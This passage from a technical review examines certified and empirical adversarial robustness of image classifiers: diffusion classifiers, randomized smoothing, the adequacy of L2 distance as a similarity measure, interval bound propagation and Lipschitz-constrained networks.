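The sum runs over the stored images x⁽ⁱ⁾ of class y. The weights sᵢ add up to one and are largest for the stored images closest to the noisy copy of x. The factor α_t/σ_t² gives less weight to noisier copies. So the ideal classifier measures the Euclidean distance from the image to a blend of similar images in each class and picks the class whose blend is closest.

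AutoAttack could not fool this ideal classifier on any test picture at either limit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate density estimates make a classifier robust, but the test was close to circular because they fitted the classifier to the training and test images together. It therefore had a copy of every test picture with the correct label. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 moves a picture by at most 1.74 in L2 distance, which would rarely bring it closer to another stored picture than to its original.

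With only the training images, the ideal classifier would have to label new photographs by their distance to stored ones. Nearest-neighbour classification also does this, and it gets only about 35% of CIFAR-10 right. The blending might improve on that, but the trained network gets 93.55%, so it must have learned something more useful than the ideal solution for its training set. The ideal classifier's robustness is therefore poor evidence about the trained network's robustness.

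### What averaging proves

Averaging over noise also makes a proof possible. Take any function g with values between 0 and 1, however erratic, and average it over Gaussian noise centred on an image x:

ḡ(x) = ∫ φ_σ(u − x) g(u) du

Here φ_σ is the bell-shaped density of the noise. Moving x shifts this density but leaves g(u) unchanged at each point u. The shift can therefore change the average by at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, per unit of L2 distance, however steep the network is.

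Chen and colleagues apply this argument to the denoising error, averaged over the D values of the image and over T noise levels. They conclude that the score of each label changes by at most

L = (1/T) Σ_t (w_t/σ_t) (√(2/π) + 2/√D)

per unit of L2 distance. The second term in the bracket is there because the image is also the target that the network tries to restore.

The constants in the printed bound need two corrections. Differentiating the target gives a term that should not be divided by σ_t, so the printed bound is too small at very high noise levels. But the constant √(2/π) is twice as large as necessary for a quantity between 0 and 1. With both corrections, the bound for a CIFAR-10 image is smaller than the printed one at every noise level below about 12, so the published radii are probably still valid.

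Chen and colleagues emphasise that the bound does not grow with the size of the image. The benefit is limited because the score is an average over all the pixel values, and the label has little effect on most of them. For example, if the classifier uses a single noise level of 0.5 with a weight of 1, L is 1.67. If the mean squared error is 0.010 under "cat" and 0.011 under "dog", the lead is 0.001. Since both scores can change, the certified radius is 0.001 / (2 × 1.67) = 0.0003.

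The actual radii were about as small. With the weights used in training, the mean certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002, and even a fully confident classifier could not have exceeded 0.39. The radii are small mainly because of the low noise levels, where dividing by a small σ_t makes the bound large. Equal weights raised the mean to 0.009. Dropping every noise level up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156, but this also discards the clearest copies of the image and may make the classifier less robust.

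The plain classifier kept 76.95% accuracy under attack at an L2 distance of 0.5, so these radii probably reflect the limits of the proof more than the limits of the classifier. A ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to a Lipschitz bound of about 1.3. When Chen and colleagues searched for the steepest slope around CIFAR-10 test pictures, they found none above 0.02, which suggests the bound is very loose.

### Adding randomized smoothing

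Randomized smoothing gives larger certified radii because it uses the share of votes for each image instead of assuming the steepest possible slope everywhere. But the base classifier has to label noisy images, and the diffusion classifier is designed for clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived ELBOs for noisy images and used them to build "noised diffusion classifiers".

The better of their two versions first removes the noise from a noisy copy x_τ without using a label. It then adds further noise to x_τ, removes all of it under each candidate label, and compares the two restored images:

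score of y = −Σ_{t>τ} w_t ‖h(x_τ) − h(x_t, y)‖²

Here h is the restored image, and t ranges over the noise levels above that of x_τ. Each copy counts as one vote for its highest-scoring label, and the usual smoothing formula gives the certified radius.

| Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
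| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' original method | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, noised diffusion classifier | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

Each row for the noised diffusion classifier comes from 512 images, so on CIFAR-10 the sampling error is again up to about four points.

Diffusion models did bring certified robustness to small photographs, in a limited sense. At an L2 distance of 0.5, the diffusion classifier has a certified accuracy of 70.7%, while attacks had reduced the accuracy of Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier to zero. No future attack can lower the 70.7% on the tested pictures, apart from the small chance of error in the sampling. The first three CIFAR-10 results also imply a mean certified radius of at least 0.25 × (0.822 + 0.707 + 0.545) = 0.52, not far below the 0.690 that ABS reached on digits.

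Much of the robustness comes from smoothing and denoising rather than from using a generative model to choose the label. An ordinary classifier applied to images denoised by a diffusion model had already reached 64.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, so choosing the label generatively added about six points.

The certificates also do not confirm the 75.67% at L-infinity 8/255. They are for a different classifier, and an L-infinity change of that size can have an L2 size of 1.74, far larger than the radii in the table. Chen and colleagues expect the plain diffusion classifier to be more robust in practice than the noised ones, because it can also use nearly clean copies, but they could not prove a comparable radius for it.

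The ImageNet results are for photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and the classifier labelled 54.4% of them correctly before any attack. Cohen and colleagues' 49% at a radius of 0.5 was for full-size photographs, which are easier to recognise. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly, also shifts each value by only 0.3 levels in a full-size photograph, compared with 1.1 in a 64 × 64 one.

Certification is extremely slow. For each CIFAR-10 image, the method uses 10,000 noisy copies, ten labels and 100 to 1,000 noise levels. Chen and colleagues put the total at 10⁸ to 10⁹ network evaluations, though these factors multiply to 10⁷ to 10⁸. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 copies and discarded unlikely labels early. Each image still took about 10⁵ seconds (28 hours) on one consumer GPU, and would have taken about 35 days without discarding labels.

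The small number of copies also limits the radius. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 3.2 times the noise level with 10,000 copies and 2.5 times with 1,000, compared with 3.8 times for the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used. More computation could therefore raise some of the radii without changing the classifier. Chen and colleagues say their method's value is mainly theoretical because it requires so much computation.

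### Do the attack results hold up?

Likelihood maximization resembles purification, a defence in which a diffusion model cleans an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Better attacks have removed much of the robustness originally reported for purifiers. Chen and colleagues themselves lowered the accuracy of the well-known purifier DiffPure from 71.29% to 44.53% at L-infinity 8/255 by using exact gradients and a larger step size. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also reports that purifiers do worse than originally claimed, and questions whether AutoAttack is reliable against them.

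*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a test in which the attacker and purifier used the same random noise. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. This attacker is stronger than a real one, who would not know the noise in advance, but the drop suggests that much of the higher figure came from noise that interfered with the attack.

These attacks targeted purifiers with ordinary networks behind them, so they do not refute the result for the robust diffusion classifier. But they do give reason for caution about its 75.67%, which comes from its inventors' own tests using approximate gradients through a random cleaning step. Exact gradients through all five moves could well lower it. The 35.94% for the plain diffusion classifier is more reliable because the attack did not need gradients through a cleaning step. It is also consistent with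 a result in *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), where a gradient attack with a limit of 0.05 reduced another diffusion classifier's accuracy from 89.44% to 42.30% and that of every competing network to 0%.

Mei, Dong and Xu (2024) point out in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* that the computation required makes more thorough tests difficult. They propose a smaller classifier that needs fewer denoising steps, and report that it is more robust and takes less computation. According to *ADBM* (2024), the robust diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation per image as the paper's own purifier.

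Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) add in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the computation diffusion classifiers need grows with the number of classes, which makes full evaluation on ImageNet impractical. The robust diffusion classifier also relies on both randomness and optimisation at test time, and they note that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on either because adaptive attacks often break them.

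Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) tried an approach that needs less compute in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*. They trained small discriminative classifiers on the internal values of a frozen diffusion model, and the best had 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The same classifier had 44% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and 37% under a simpler gradient attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than accuracy under one of its component attacks, so 56% overstates the classifier's robustness. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged its gradients over the random noise. With the noise fixed, the internal values still gave more protection against small changes than those of an ordinary network, but much less than adversarial training.

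### Is it the denoising or the generative model?

In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, the diffusion network's architecture and random noise were not enough to make it robust without training on denoising. To save time, they had altered the network to make its predictions for all ten labels at once. They then trained this version directly to pick the right label instead of to remove noise. It labelled 82.48% of the test pictures correctly but had 0% accuracy under attack, and it could no longer generate images. The attacks can therefore defeat a randomised classifier of this design, which makes the results for the denoising version more credible.

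In *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) tested a generative classifier that does not learn by denoising. It turns an image into a series of discrete symbols, from coarse to fine, and predicts them in order. On 100 ImageNet classes, it had 89.32% accuracy, compared with 90.30% for a diffusion classifier, and used 89 times less computation. On sketches of the same kinds of object, it had only 34.0% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for an ordinary network. They conclude that robustness to such shifts probably comes from training on denoising rather than from generative modelling itself. Sketches are not adversarial perturbations, so this conclusion may not apply to attacks.

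Their likelihoods were also very sensitive to small changes. Barely visible noise changed 69% of an image's symbols. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy versions raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 83.30% to 88.26%. The diffusion classifier has this kind of averaging built in, unlike Zimmermann and colleagues' single path.

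## Does Euclidean distance measure similarity between images?

Zimmermann and colleagues had built a classifier that labelled photographs accurately and modelled them well, yet every attack on it succeeded. At the end of their paper, they conjectured that digits had been different because Euclidean distance may be a useful measure on MNIST but not on real images. They did not test this. ABS scores digits by Euclidean distance, and its proof of robustness depends on that distance.

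### Two claims in one conjecture

The statement that L2 distance is "useful" combines two claims:

- **(a) Close images look alike.** If two images are very close in L2 distance, people see the same thing in both.
- **(b) Distance predicts the class.** An image is closer in L2 distance to examples of its own class than to examples of any other.

Only claim (a) has to hold for a certificate to be meaningful. With a certified radius of 0.5, the classifier gives the same label to every image within 0.5 of the original. That is desirable if all of those images show the same object, but if some show something else, the classifier is provably wrong about them. The distance between two photographs of cats doesn't matter. If their values typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, two 224 × 224 colour photographs are about 116 apart, but that doesn't change what a radius of 0.5 around each of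 them means.

The ABS proof also needs claim (b), because the radius it certifies is at most half the difference between the image's distance to the nearest reconstruction from a wrong class and its distance to the nearest one from the correct class. Suppose a cat photograph is 20 away from its nearest reconstruction as a cat and 19 away from its nearest reconstruction as a dog. ABS then answers "dog" and certifies nothing, even if nobody could see a change of 0.5 in the photograph.

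So claim (b) can fail on photographs while claim (a) holds at the radii people certify. In that case, the ABS proof would be useless for photographs, but certificates obtained in other ways would still be worth having.

### What a radius amounts to

One way to judge how visible a change of a given L2 size could be is to spread it evenly over the image, so that each value changes by that size divided by the square root of the number of values. The table converts the usual attack limits to levels out of 255 in this way and compares them with a harmless change, brightening the whole image by 10 levels.

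| Image | L2 limit | Change per value, spread evenly | L2 size of brightening by 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 1.5 | 13.7 levels | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 2.2 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 0.5 | 0.33 levels | 15.2 |

The brightened digit is within its limit, but the brightened photograph is at 30 times its limit. Spreading a distance of 0.5 evenly over the photograph would change every value by a third of a level, which an ordinary image file cannot store because it holds only whole levels. An attacker could instead change about 16,000 of the 150,528 values by one level each, or a single value by half its range. Neither change seems likely to turn one object into another.

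Shifting an image can produce an even larger L2 distance than brightening it. When a photograph moves sideways by one pixel, each value replaces its neighbour. If neighbouring values typically differ by 10 levels, the L2 distance is again about 15, and it would be larger for a picture full of grass or fur.

Euclidean distance measures similarity no better for digits than for natural images. Moving a sharp-edged vertical stroke 20 pixels tall by one pixel turns 20 pixels white on one side and 20 black on the other, a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. With a column of grey pixels along each edge, the distance is still about 4.5, or three times the limit of 1.5. This is why the centring of MNIST digits matters so much.

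### What people see in altered photographs

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar. Lp distances include L2 and L-infinity. L0, which counts changed pixels, is usually grouped with them.

Two images can look similar even when the Euclidean (L2) distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues point to two 32 × 32 pictures, of a dog and a horse, that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. Each looked much like its original but was at least 15.83 away from it in L2 distance, more than 30 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Certificates at that limit are still true, but they don't cover harmless shifts and rotations like these.

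To test whether a small distance is sufficient for similarity, they took 100 CIFAR-10 images and made two altered versions of each, both exactly 6 from the original in L2 distance. They started one version from an image with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the other from an image with low SSIM. They then showed the originals and the two sets of altered images to separate groups, 99 people in all, who chose one of the ten labels for each image.

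People labelled 93% of the originals correctly, 89% of the high-similarity versions and 57% of the low-similarity ones. The first two figures do not differ significantly. So at the same L2 distance, some changes hardly affected people's accuracy, while others led them to the wrong label almost half the time. In a similar experiment with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, accuracy was 91% on the originals, 79% on the milder alterations and 36% on the harsher ones.

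This shows that claim (a) fails on photographs at a distance of 6, but not that it fails at the usual limit of 0.5. A distance of 6 is 12 times that limit and changes each value by about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller distances than they used.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used human judgments of similarity instead of a distance formula. Their program showed a person up to 20 altered versions of an image, the person picked the ones that looked closest to the original, and the program generated new candidates from those. About ten rounds were enough to find an image that fooled the classifier. Different people made similar choices, but these could differ from a selection based on an Lp-norm. The method also fooled networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using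 images that Salamati and colleagues describe as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one full-size ImageNet photograph and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another. These changes had L2 sizes of 19 and 22. Random noise of the same size was invisible. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by 13 levels also produces an L2 distance of about 20.

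No single radius works for both kinds of change. A classifier that is robust only up to 18 around the goldfinch may still fail when someone brightens the photograph by 13 levels. A classifier that is robust up to 20 must label the pineapple as a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues show that this dilemma arises whenever some image of another class is closer to the original than some image of the same class. They expect it in any dataset with small objects, since a small L2 change can cover one up.

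All of these distances are far above 0.5, and an attacker would need 38 times that distance to swap the goldfinch for the pineapple. Claim (a) therefore seems to hold at the radii used for photographs. The main problem with L2 distance there is that these radii exclude many changes that people would consider trivial.

### How well L2 distance predicts human judgements

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared distances with people's judgements on a much larger scale. They cut 64 × 64 pixel patches from photographs and distorted each patch in two ways, for example with noise, blur, a shift, compression or the output of a neural network. People then said which version was closer to the original. The dataset contains about 484,000 such judgements.

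Some of the distances they tested compare the internal values that a neural network computes for two patches. The network was trained earlier on another task, such as classifying photographs. The distance is the squared difference between the rescaled values, averaged over positions in the patch and summed over layers.

| How the closer patch was chosen | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
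| Random guessing | 50% |
| L2 distance | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| Distances inside three trained networks | 67.0% to 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

A distance can score higher than people do. For example, if four out of five people prefer one patch, a distance that picks it scores 80%, while two randomly chosen people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

L2 distance is a weak guide to similarity between photographs, though better than chance. For example, blurring an image changes its look a great deal but its pixel values very little. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, attributes the problem to Lp-norms counting all pixels equally, while people rely more on those that form edges. SSIM did no better. Sharif and colleagues found that it was 0.89 out of 1 for two pictures of different animals but only 0.36 for the slightly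 transformed horse picture and its original.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a study by Wolters and colleagues with 11,524 judgements of pairs of satellite images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, which ranks versions of an image exactly as L2 distance does, predicted people's choices hardly better than chance. *VLIC* (2025), a paper on image compression, says it is well known that this ratio matches human judgement poorly, and gives it the least weight in its analysis.

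There may be no single right distance between images. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collected a million judgements on 25,000 sets of three images and argues that similarity depends on which aspect people have in mind, whereas L2, SSIM and the learned distances all reduce it to one number. Distances that match people's judgements better also bring a new weakness. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) found in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that invisible perturbations could reverse the rankings of every such metric they tested.

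These studies support only part of the conjecture. They used distortions that people could usually see, so they provide little evidence about a distance of 0.5. Each of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons used two patches from the same photograph, so the study did not test whether distance predicts the class. The conjecture also compares digits with natural images, but none of these studies asked people to judge digits.

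### Does L2 distance work on digits?

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, excluding 1s because many look like 7s, and found a 4 and a 9 at an L2 distance of 2.83. The image halfway between them is 1.415 from each. A classifier can give that image only one label, so if it labels both digits correctly, it cannot be robust around both at the usual limit of 1.5.

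He also added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4. The result was still clearly a 4, but its Euclidean distance from the original was 4.8, much further than the 9. L-infinity distance ordered the cases correctly, since the noisy 4 was 0.3 from the original and any two digits of different classes were at least 0.76 apart.

Claim (b) therefore has exceptions even on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance with no exceptions is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because with such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every other image perfectly. The conjecture depends on how often L2 distance predicts the correct class. Nearest-neighbour classification with L2 distance is correct for 96.9% of images on MNIST and about 35% on CIFAR-10.

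### Changing the digit inside a certified radius

Claim (a) can fail on digits too, if the radius is large enough. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes that make people see a different digit while the classifier keeps its old label. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples. Most attacks are instead designed to change the classifier's label without changing the digit that people see.

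Their program slightly rotated and shifted images from other classes to line them up with the original digit, then searched for a close match. It then altered the original to resemble the match, within a fixed limit. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new label.

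| L-infinity limit | Success rate, made by program | Success rate, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a limit of 0.4, an editor can fade white strokes to 0.6 and add new strokes at 0.4, so the strokes they want to hide are barely brighter than the ones they added.

Another team had proved that its network had at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on their 100 program-made examples at that limit. It gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof suggests it should, but it matched the label people gave the altered images only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction has 60%). On the 50 handmade examples, it matched people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof is mathematically correct, but the region it covers includes images of other digits, which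 the network is then guaranteed to mislabel.

Other robust classifiers also gave the altered digits their original labels. The table shows how often each classifier's label matched the human one, counting only the altered digits that people read as a new digit.

| Classifier | About 26 changed pixels | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
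| ABS with rounded pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

The middle column rests on about 21 images, so each one accounts for nearly five percentage points. Still, the ordinary network did best in every column. Rounding illustrates the problem clearly because some of the small changes it erases form a new digit. In a further test, networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

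Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this fault because MNIST contains no such images, and its uniform digits leave wide gaps between the classes. A network can also rely on features that predict the label only in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and is hard to change with small perturbations, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with human readings more often, though still less often than the undefended network did.

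These results don't undermine the L2 radii for ABS, because the altered digits are far from their originals in L2 distance. Changing 100 pixels by 0.4 gives a distance of 4. Sharif and colleagues lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 3% by editing about 35 pixels by hand in each digit, and fully flipping that many pixels gives a distance of 5.9. The mean radius for ABS is 0.690, less than half the 1.415 at which Goodfellow's two closest digits meet. Nobody in these studies asked people to read digits altered by 0.690, so claim (a) is plausible at that distance but untested.

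### Is the size of the code a better explanation?

The other explanation that Zimmermann and colleagues mention is that a robust generative classifier needs a small code, like the eight numbers in ABS. They credit this idea to *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020). That paper more modestly suggests limiting the power of the generative model, for instance by choosing the size of the code carefully.

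The evidence comes from a new attack on ABS that works around the lack of a direct gradient. Chen, Xie and Zhu let the search for the best code finish, moved a few steps back from that code, and computed a gradient through the short path that leads to it again. They attacked versions of ABS with three code sizes, trained only to tell 3s from 5s. The table gives the mean L2 change needed to fool each version. These values are half the published figures because the paper's pixels run from −1 to 1. The older attack is the one Schott and colleagues designed for ABS.

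| Numbers in the code | New attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.43 | 3.08 |
| 16 | 2.07 | 2.83 |
| 32 | 1.95 | 2.67 |

ABS was less robust with larger codes. In the redrawn images, the model of 3s could not reproduce a 5 well with a code of eight numbers but could with 32, so the rival reconstruction came closer to the image and the margin shrank. Chen, Xie and Zhu describe codes that draw the wrong digit as holes in the model, and found no significant improvement when they tried to exclude unusual codes from the search.

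Quadrupling the code size lowered the distance by only 20%, and most of the drop came from the first doubling. Three measurements on two digits are too few to extrapolate far, but they don't suggest that the distance would fall to zero. Code size mattered even less for an older defence that redraws every image with a single generative model, where the distance fell by 3% between codes of 8 and 32 numbers. The diffusion classifiers withstood many attacks without any small code.

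Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't use a code either, yet it does far worse on photographs than on digits. L2 distance therefore fails to predict the class of a photograph regardless of the code's size.

For ABS, the two explanations describe the same difficulty. On photographs, a small code misses too much detail, while a large one can let a class's model reconstruct images from other classes. Either way, the correct class's reconstruction is hardly closer to the image in L2 distance than those of the other classes. If the code is reversible and as large as the image, every class can reproduce every image exactly, so all the reconstruction distances are zero and the classifier needs another way to choose a label.

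The Euclidean conjecture therefore explains well why the ABS proof does not carry over to photographs, but it is a poor explanation of why attacks fooled Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier on every picture. Those attacks changed the pictures by an L2 distance of only 0.5, which is too little to turn a cat into a truck for a human viewer. An adversarially trained network kept about 85% accuracy at the same distance, so using L2 distance did not prevent a classifier from being robust there.

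## How much can be certified on photographs today?

Adversarial training makes photograph classifiers much harder to fool, but it doesn't provide a proof of robustness. For discriminative classifiers, most published proofs come from three methods: training a network on boxes of possible values, building it from layers with a known Lipschitz constant, and randomized smoothing. Each can certify more than 90% of MNIST digits at a large radius. On ImageNet, only randomized smoothing certifies more than half of the photographs, and only in L2 distance.

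### Boxes that widen from layer to layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) deals with L-infinity changes. If every pixel value can move by up to ε, the possible images fill a box, with an interval of half-width ε around each value. IBP then works out an interval for every number the network computes. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives a rule that amounts to

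new centre = W × old centre, new half-width = |W| × old half-width

The formula uses |W|, which is W without its minus signs, because a negative weight widens an interval as much as a positive one of the same size. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each interval. IBP certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

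IBP's intervals are valid but often too wide. For example, if a two-pixel image is (0.7, 0.3) with ε = 0.1, and the first layer computes the sum and the difference of the pixels, the sum is 1.0 ± 0.2 and the difference is 0.4 ± 0.2. If the second layer adds them, IBP gives 1.4 ± 0.4. But the result is twice the first pixel, so its true range is 1.4 ± 0.2. IBP's upper bound combines the maximum sum with the maximum difference, which no image can produce because the maximum sum needs a brighter second pixel and the maximum difference needs a darker one. Ten layers of sums and differences like these would make the intervals 32 times too wide.

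Training therefore has to keep the boxes narrow. Certified training calculates the error for the worst case in the final box, where the correct class has its lowest score and the others have their highest, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. This makes the network easy to verify but less accurate. Replacing the boxes with tighter bounds makes the trained networks worse, apparently because the error then changes less smoothly during training.

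Newer methods train on a mixture of two errors, one from an actual attack and one from the box:

(1 − α) × error under attack + α × error from the box

The mixture is not a valid bound on the worst case, but it doesn't need to be, because a separate program verifies the finished network. This program starts with bounds tighter than boxes. Where these fail, it splits a ReLU into two cases, positive input and negative input, and bounds each separately. Brau and colleagues point out that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the number of cases can become very large. De Palma (2026) allowed up to 600 seconds per image in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

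### What box training costs on photographs

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report the newest results in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a "student" with the same seven-layer design to match, on an attacked image, the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered one, while the box error keeps the student verifiable. One of their datasets is Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

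| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Teacher, unaltered images | Teacher, under attack | Student, unaltered images | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

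The teachers have almost no certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues tried to verify ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and every attempt failed.

Loose proofs are no longer the main problem for the students. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.8% and 36.7%, so a perfect verifier could add at most one point. The main limit is the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is only 53.7%, 20 points lower than its teacher's. On MNIST, the same training lowers that accuracy by 0.6 points, at a radius nearly ten times as large. The boxes are probably easier to keep narrow on digits, because thresholding the pixels in the first layer removes most of the uncertainty before it spreads.

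Progress at 8/255 has almost stopped. Plain IBP, retrained with modern settings, certifies 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, half a point less than the newest method. De Palma's own method averaged 35.05% ± 0.50 over six training runs, so a half-point difference could be due to chance. At 2/255, by contrast, certified accuracy has risen from 56.0% to 65.1%. Both papers report that SortNet, a network whose layers cannot amplify L-infinity changes, does better at 8/255, with 40.4% certified accuracy and 54.8% accuracy on unaltered images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

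He also tested certification on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. His network classified 28.6% of the unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 1/255, it classified 18.4% correctly under attack, and 14.1% were certified.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

SortNet belongs to the second family, networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. Most of these networks are certified against changes of bounded L2 size. Certifying an image takes one forward pass, and the guarantee is deterministic.

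It is hard to build a network that is both constrained and accurate. A layer with a constant of 1 may preserve distances in one direction and shrink them in all the others. After many such layers, the scores barely change with the image, the leads are small, and the bound of 1 is far above any slope the network really has. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they only rotate or reflect, which preserves every distance. Ordinary training steps make the matrices lose their orthogonality, and restoring it took so much computation that most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters.

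Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a cheaper way to train them. Each step multiplies the matrix X by a small rotation:

X_new = X exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A

For any such A, exp(A) is exactly orthogonal. Computing it in full is slow, but training steps in large networks are so small that I + A + A²/2 is often accurate enough. An exact correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

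LipNeXt also has no convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position up, down, left or right, and uses the orthogonal matrices for the rest of the mixing.

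On CIFAR-10, extra data helped much more than extra parameters. A version with 256 million parameters had 85.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Its certified accuracy was 73.2% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 43.3% at 108/255 (0.42). A version a quarter of the size did better at the larger radius (45.9%) because the bigger network overfitted the 50,000 training pictures. Adding pictures generated by a diffusion model raised the bigger network's certified accuracy at that radius from 43.3% to 54.9%, and then doubling the network's size added only 0.9 points. The largest version had 92.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures, close to an ordinary network's, and 81.7% certified accuracy at 0.14.

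ImageNet has far more training images, and there size did help. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii, each with up to two billion parameters:

- **At 0.14**, the largest model had 57.0% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 41.2% certified. The best earlier network had certified 40.7% with the help of generated images, and 37.6% without them. LipNeXt used none.
- **At 1.0**, the largest model had 41.0% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 22.4% certified, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

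In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network 16 times larger raised certified accuracy at 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, or just under two points per doubling. Going from one to two billion parameters on all 1,000 classes added 1.3 points. These gains are slow, but earlier designs had stopped improving at a much smaller size. Training has also become more practical. With eight GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for an earlier design with 86 million.

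Even at two billion parameters, LipNeXt underfits ImageNet badly. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) explains why a low Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy. When two similar images have different correct labels, a network with a low constant can't change its scores much between them, so its confidence is spread over several classes. Multiplying all the scores by 32 would sharpen the confidence without changing any label or certified radius, because the gaps between scores would grow by the same factor as the constant. But the training loss does depend on the scale. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with a constant of 32 was much more accurate than one trained with a constant of 1. Networks with higher constants are generally easier to fool, so choosing the constant means trading accuracy against robustness.

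### Smoothing with a denoiser

According to *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Lecuyer and colleagues used randomized smoothing to obtain the first nontrivial certificates on ImageNet. Later work builds on the result of Cohen and colleagues, who reached 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5.

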